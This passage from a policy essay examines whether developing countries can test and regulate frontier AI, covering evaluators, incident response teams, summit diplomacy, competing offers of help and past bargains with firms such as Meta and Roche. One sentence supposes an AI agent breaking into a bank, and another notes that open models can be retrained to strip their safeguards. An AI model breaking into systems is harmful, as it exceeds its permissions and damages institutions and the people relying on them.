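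These figures matter more for building AI than for testing it. Someone testing a closed model sends questions to the company's machines. Even a very large open model fits on one or two servers, each with eight advanced chips and a price of a few hundred thousand dollars. Testing AI agents costs more, because evaluators have to build realistic environments for them to act in, but a government without a large data centre could still do useful tests. *A Market, Not a Participant* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that Nsengiyumva named compute and energy as the biggest constraints, which is probably true for a country that wants to build AI.

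People who can test an AI model for dangerous abilities are scarcer than people who can adapt one. In one man's experience, even the second group was hard to hire from. Carl Mabuka wrote in Rwanda's *New Times* that he had looked for one person in Kigali to adapt a half-trained language model to Kinyarwanda. He found two, but neither had free time that year (*From Policy to People*, republished by allAfrica, 2026). Britain's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff, but the Scientific Panel found that most governments in advanced economies lack the technical staff to keep up.

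Finally, a regulator needs the legal power to demand documents, keep a product off the market and impose fines. Without that power, its evaluators can only ask the company to cooperate. Amir Banifatemi, who is responsible for AI ethics at the technology firm Cognizant, told an event in New Delhi that "there is no penalty of not being safe", Digital Watch reports.

### Institutes and incident teams

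Kenya is the only one of Africa's 54 states in the international network of AI safety institutes, and none of the 33 Latin American and Caribbean states belongs to it. Some governments, such as India's, have institutes outside the network, so the number of states in these regions with an institute could be a little higher. Membership does not prove that a country can test frontier models by itself, and Adan and colleagues found no record of Kenya running such a test.

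Computer security incident response teams help banks, ministries and power companies detect and stop cyberattacks, so they would probably deal with an AI agent that broke into a bank. Gill's figures are 500 teams in high-income countries and six in low-income ones. That averages about six teams for each of the 85 or so high-income economies, and one for every four low-income countries. Most rich countries have a team for each critical industry.

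The World Bank (2025) counts countries instead, using 2024 data from the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, an international association. At least one incident response team was operating in 5 of the 22 countries in Western and Central Africa and in 10 of the 26 in Eastern and Southern Africa, or 15 of 48 (31%) in total. The count may miss teams that have no contact with the association, but it is better evidence than Gill's of how many countries have no team.

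This gap is fairly cheap to narrow. With the Bank's support, Ghana expanded a team of three civil servants into an authority with more than 100 staff between 2014 and 2023. The Bank provided $270 million in loans and grants to 64 countries over about a decade, an average of roughly $4 million each.

A working team can also give a government something to trade. KT Press cites a UN panel's view that no single company or country is likely to see enough AI incidents to identify every emerging pattern. An incident report from Accra could therefore be useful in London. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) lists technical authority, trusted information and back channels as the essentials in a cyber crisis. Most decision-makers lack access to the strongest models, as well as the data, tools or contacts to prepare for the next one.

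### Small teams and a full calendar

Between July and November 2026, a government that wanted to follow the main talks on AI needed people in Geneva, Shanghai, New York, Paris and Bridgetown. BRICS countries also had a summit in New Delhi. Christopher Painter, a former American cyber diplomat, notes in Digital Watch's *Open Forum #3 Cyberdefense and AI in Developing Economies* that the growing number of cybersecurity forums strains smaller countries. He also worries that AI will distract them from basics such as incident teams and trained police.

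Kenya copes by relying heavily on Thigo. Some countries sign without attending, as Kenya and Nigeria apparently did at Seoul, which keeps them on the list of signatories but gives them little chance to change the text.

A government can also lose influence by letting others represent it. For years, the Marshall Islands was often represented at the International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, by staff of the private Virginia company that runs its shipping registry. In 2015 the foreign minister, Tony de Brum, went to London to represent the country himself and ask for limits on ships' emissions. Governments agreed on a first emissions target three years later, after pressure from a coalition of Pacific and European states. A ministry without AI specialists could similarly come to rely on a company's advisers for its position on that company's products.

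Visas are a bigger problem for the researchers a small delegation would need than for ministers. In 2018 many African researchers missed a workshop in Montreal at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, because Canada refused their visas or did not issue them in time. Another leading conference, ICLR, met in Kigali in 2023, partly to avoid such problems. In December 2025 President Trump suspended most visitor and student visas for Nigerians, exempting diplomats. If the suspension still applies when the second Global Dialogue meets in New York in May 2027, Nigeria's ambassador can attend, but a Hausa-speaking evaluator from Abuja might not get a visa.

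Short preparation time is the barrier that hosts could most easily remove. Britain began formal discussions with other governments about two months before Bletchley, and Bridgetown came about two months after Guterres said there was no time to prepare a summit properly. In two months, a ministry with two AI specialists would have to read the drafts, consult the health, finance and security ministries, and agree on a position with neighbouring countries. The Swiss government announced the main priorities for its 2027 summit ten months ahead.

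### Who offers help, and what each giver gains

Developing countries have several offers of help besides the UN's proposed fund and its network of centres. A good way to compare them is by what a country would still have if the donor withdrew.

Nsengiyumva said Rwanda's National AI Agency was ready to host shared testing and to help other African countries learn to evaluate advanced systems. Few of these countries could hire a hundred evaluators, but together they might pay for one good team. That team could also test for risks that outsiders overlook, such as the Scientific Panel's example of an AI-powered scam in East Africa that uses mobile money and a local language. As host, Rwanda would gain prestige, jobs and some influence over what the evaluators test.

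Rwanda's national AI agency is new. Whitehead (2026), in *Rwanda Approves National AI Agency*, reported its approval in June and called it the first dedicated AI institution in Africa, although Nigeria's National Centre for Artificial Intelligence and Robotics is older. His September article gave no budget or timetable for the agency. Gaining other governments' trust may be harder than finding money. The Democratic Republic of the Congo accuses Rwanda of backing rebels on its territory, and UN investigators have supported the accusation, so the Congolese government is unlikely to rely on a Rwandan agency for its tests. A centre that answered to the African Union would have a better chance of being trusted.

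The Global South Network for Trustworthy AI, a network of research and campaign groups, launched at the New Delhi summit in February 2026. Its founders include Digital Futures Lab and a centre at IIT Madras, both in India, and ITS Rio in Brazil. According to Digital Watch, it planned five projects for its first year: multilingual tests, a classification of harms to women, guidelines for government procurement, better evaluation methods, and a study of whether AI tools help doctors.

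The members gain funding and standing, and governments can reuse the published methods without asking permission. But the network has no legal powers and depends partly on companies for data and infrastructure. Its task is also very large, and the Masakhane African Language Hub, which supports it, works on only about 50 African languages. Balaraman Ravindran of IIT Madras warned that several such networks were starting at once and said they should coordinate.

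China's World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) grew from 29 members at its founding in July 2026 to 37 by August. SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards, lists members in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*. They include 13 African countries, among them Kenya, South Africa and Ethiopia but not Nigeria, and five from Latin America and the Caribbean, including Brazil. SESEC repeats a Chinese estimate that the members have nearly half of the world's people. The share is closer to 40%, and China accounts for more than two-fifths of that.

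A council makes the organisation's decisions and a secretariat carries them out. Its priorities are capacity building, matching suppliers of AI with buyers, and supporting the UN, but not independent testing of frontier models. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) quotes President Xi Jinping describing it as an answer to the call of the Global South. InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026) reports that he also offered developing countries 5,000 places on AI courses and seminars. If only the other 36 members shared them, each would get about 140. China gains customers and influence over the rules, and SESEC thinks it unclear whether members will have a real say or simply adopt Chinese-led standards. Kenya now belongs to both this organisation and the mostly Western network of safety institutes,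 which gives it two sources of training and some room to compare them.

Chinese companies' open models may help more with testing than the organisation does. A government can download such a model, examine its inner workings and keep its data at home, and the developer cannot cut off access. Rwandan evaluators could practise on one without needing permission. But the developer also cannot stop misuse, and anyone can retrain the model to remove its safeguards. The country would still depend on a foreign company for the next version. At a Cairo forum in September 2026, former Egyptian prime minister Essam Sharaf warned that AI could deepen the Global South's dependence on outside software, algorithms, data, computing power and knowledge. His warning appears in Global Times' *China provides practical pathway for Global South countries to seize opportunities* (2026), a Chinese state media article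 that otherwise promotes Chinese open models.

In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up the American AI Exports Program, which supports groups of companies that offer foreign buyers chips, data centres, models, security and applications as a package. Federal agencies can help with finance. The order's stated aims are to extend American leadership and reduce reliance on the technology of America's adversaries. Buyers get some of the best equipment available, but the companies that supply the models also supply the security.

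The supply of advanced AI chips also depends on decisions in Washington, on which developing countries have no vote. In January 2025 the Biden administration announced limits on how many of these chips most countries could buy, including Kenya, Nigeria, Brazil and India. The Trump administration dropped the plan in May, before companies had to comply.

Agreements with companies vary more. Kenya's declaration with Anthropic covers training and evaluation but has no announced budget. Kenya also has a deal with Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 for a $1 billion data centre north of Nairobi, partly to support eCitizen, the government's online services, according to the Institute for Security Studies' *Data centre investments are a gamble for Africa*. Zawya's *New frontier* reports that in Kigali, a foundation with seed money from the African firm Cassava Technologies plans to give computing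 grants to 25,000 innovators. The companies gain customers who are used to their systems. To form its own judgement of a system and act on it, a government would need a contract that gives it the right to test the system, publish the results, and take its data elsewhere if the results are bad.

| Offer | What the giver gains | What remains if the giver leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Rwanda's shared testing | Prestige, jobs, influence over tests | Evaluators in the countries that sent staff |
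| Global South Network | Funding and standing for its members | Published tests and procurement guidelines |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Customers and influence over rules for China | Trained people |
| Chinese open models | Developers who build on Chinese technology | The model, without updates |
| American AI Exports Program | Sales, and less Chinese competition | Equipment that needs American parts and support |
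| Company agreements | Customers and goodwill | Trained staff, but no hosted services |

Shared testing and the research network do most to help a country form its own judgement, but both are short of money and have no right of access to closed models. The American packages and the cloud deals increase dependence the most, although they deliver useful systems sooner. Secondments, which the Scientific Panel suggests for regulators, could be a cheap addition. For example, a Rwandan official who spent a year at the British institute would bring the skills home.

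### Can a country win terms without this capacity?

Nsengiyumva's word "ceremonial" is too strong in some cases. Governments regularly win concessions on technology that they couldn't build or fully test.

The clearest cases involve markets. In July 2024, Brazil's data protection authority ordered Meta to stop training AI on Brazilians' public posts. Meta switched off some of its AI features in the country, but by the end of August it had agreed to notify users, make it easier for them to object and exclude under-18s' accounts. Also in July 2024, Nigeria's consumer protection commission fined Meta $220 million over its handling of users' data. Meta warned that it might have to withdraw Facebook and Instagram from Nigeria. A tribunal upheld the fine in April 2025, and both services stayed.

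The Nigerian and Brazilian regulators needed laws, lawyers and patience, though not a laboratory. The Nigerian investigation took 38 months. A large market also helps, and Rwanda has about a fifteenth as many people as Nigeria or Brazil. Countries that regulate technology companies can also come under pressure themselves. In July 2025 the United States opened a trade investigation into Brazil that covered its treatment of digital companies.

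A large coalition can win less than a single country that is able to act alone. In October 2020 India and South Africa asked the World Trade Organization to suspend patents and other intellectual property rules for COVID-19 vaccines, tests and treatments. More than 100 countries supported them, but several rich governments resisted. The agreement reached in June 2022 was much narrower than the proposal, covered only vaccines, and came after the worst shortages were over. Brazil had done better alone in 2001, when it threatened to let a state laboratory copy an HIV drug made by Roche. The threat worked because Brazil could make the drug, and Roche cut the price by 40%.

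Minerals can attract factories but give a country little leverage over AI companies. Indonesia banned exports of raw nickel ore in 2020 to force companies to process it there. Companies built the plants, but Chinese firms control about three-quarters of the refining capacity. The Democratic Republic of the Congo mines most of the world's cobalt, which goes mainly into batteries. A cobalt embargo would hurt carmakers long before it slowed a frontier AI developer, whose chips come from Taiwan.

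A country that a great power needs can get results quickly through an alliance. According to a headline that appeared alongside MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization*, the United States relaxed its AI chip curbs for the United Arab Emirates after Emirati support in the conflict with Iran. The Emirates could also afford the chips, whereas a poorer ally might get the same permission and be unable to use it.

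The governments that succeeded could check whether the concessions they won were carried out. Brazilian officials could see whether Meta had notified its users, and the health ministry could see the price of the drug. But a government without evaluators has no way to tell whether a company has kept a promise that its model won't help make a pathogen. Countries with a large market or useful allies would therefore do well to bargain first for access to models and training for evaluators, since they need both to enforce any other safety promise.
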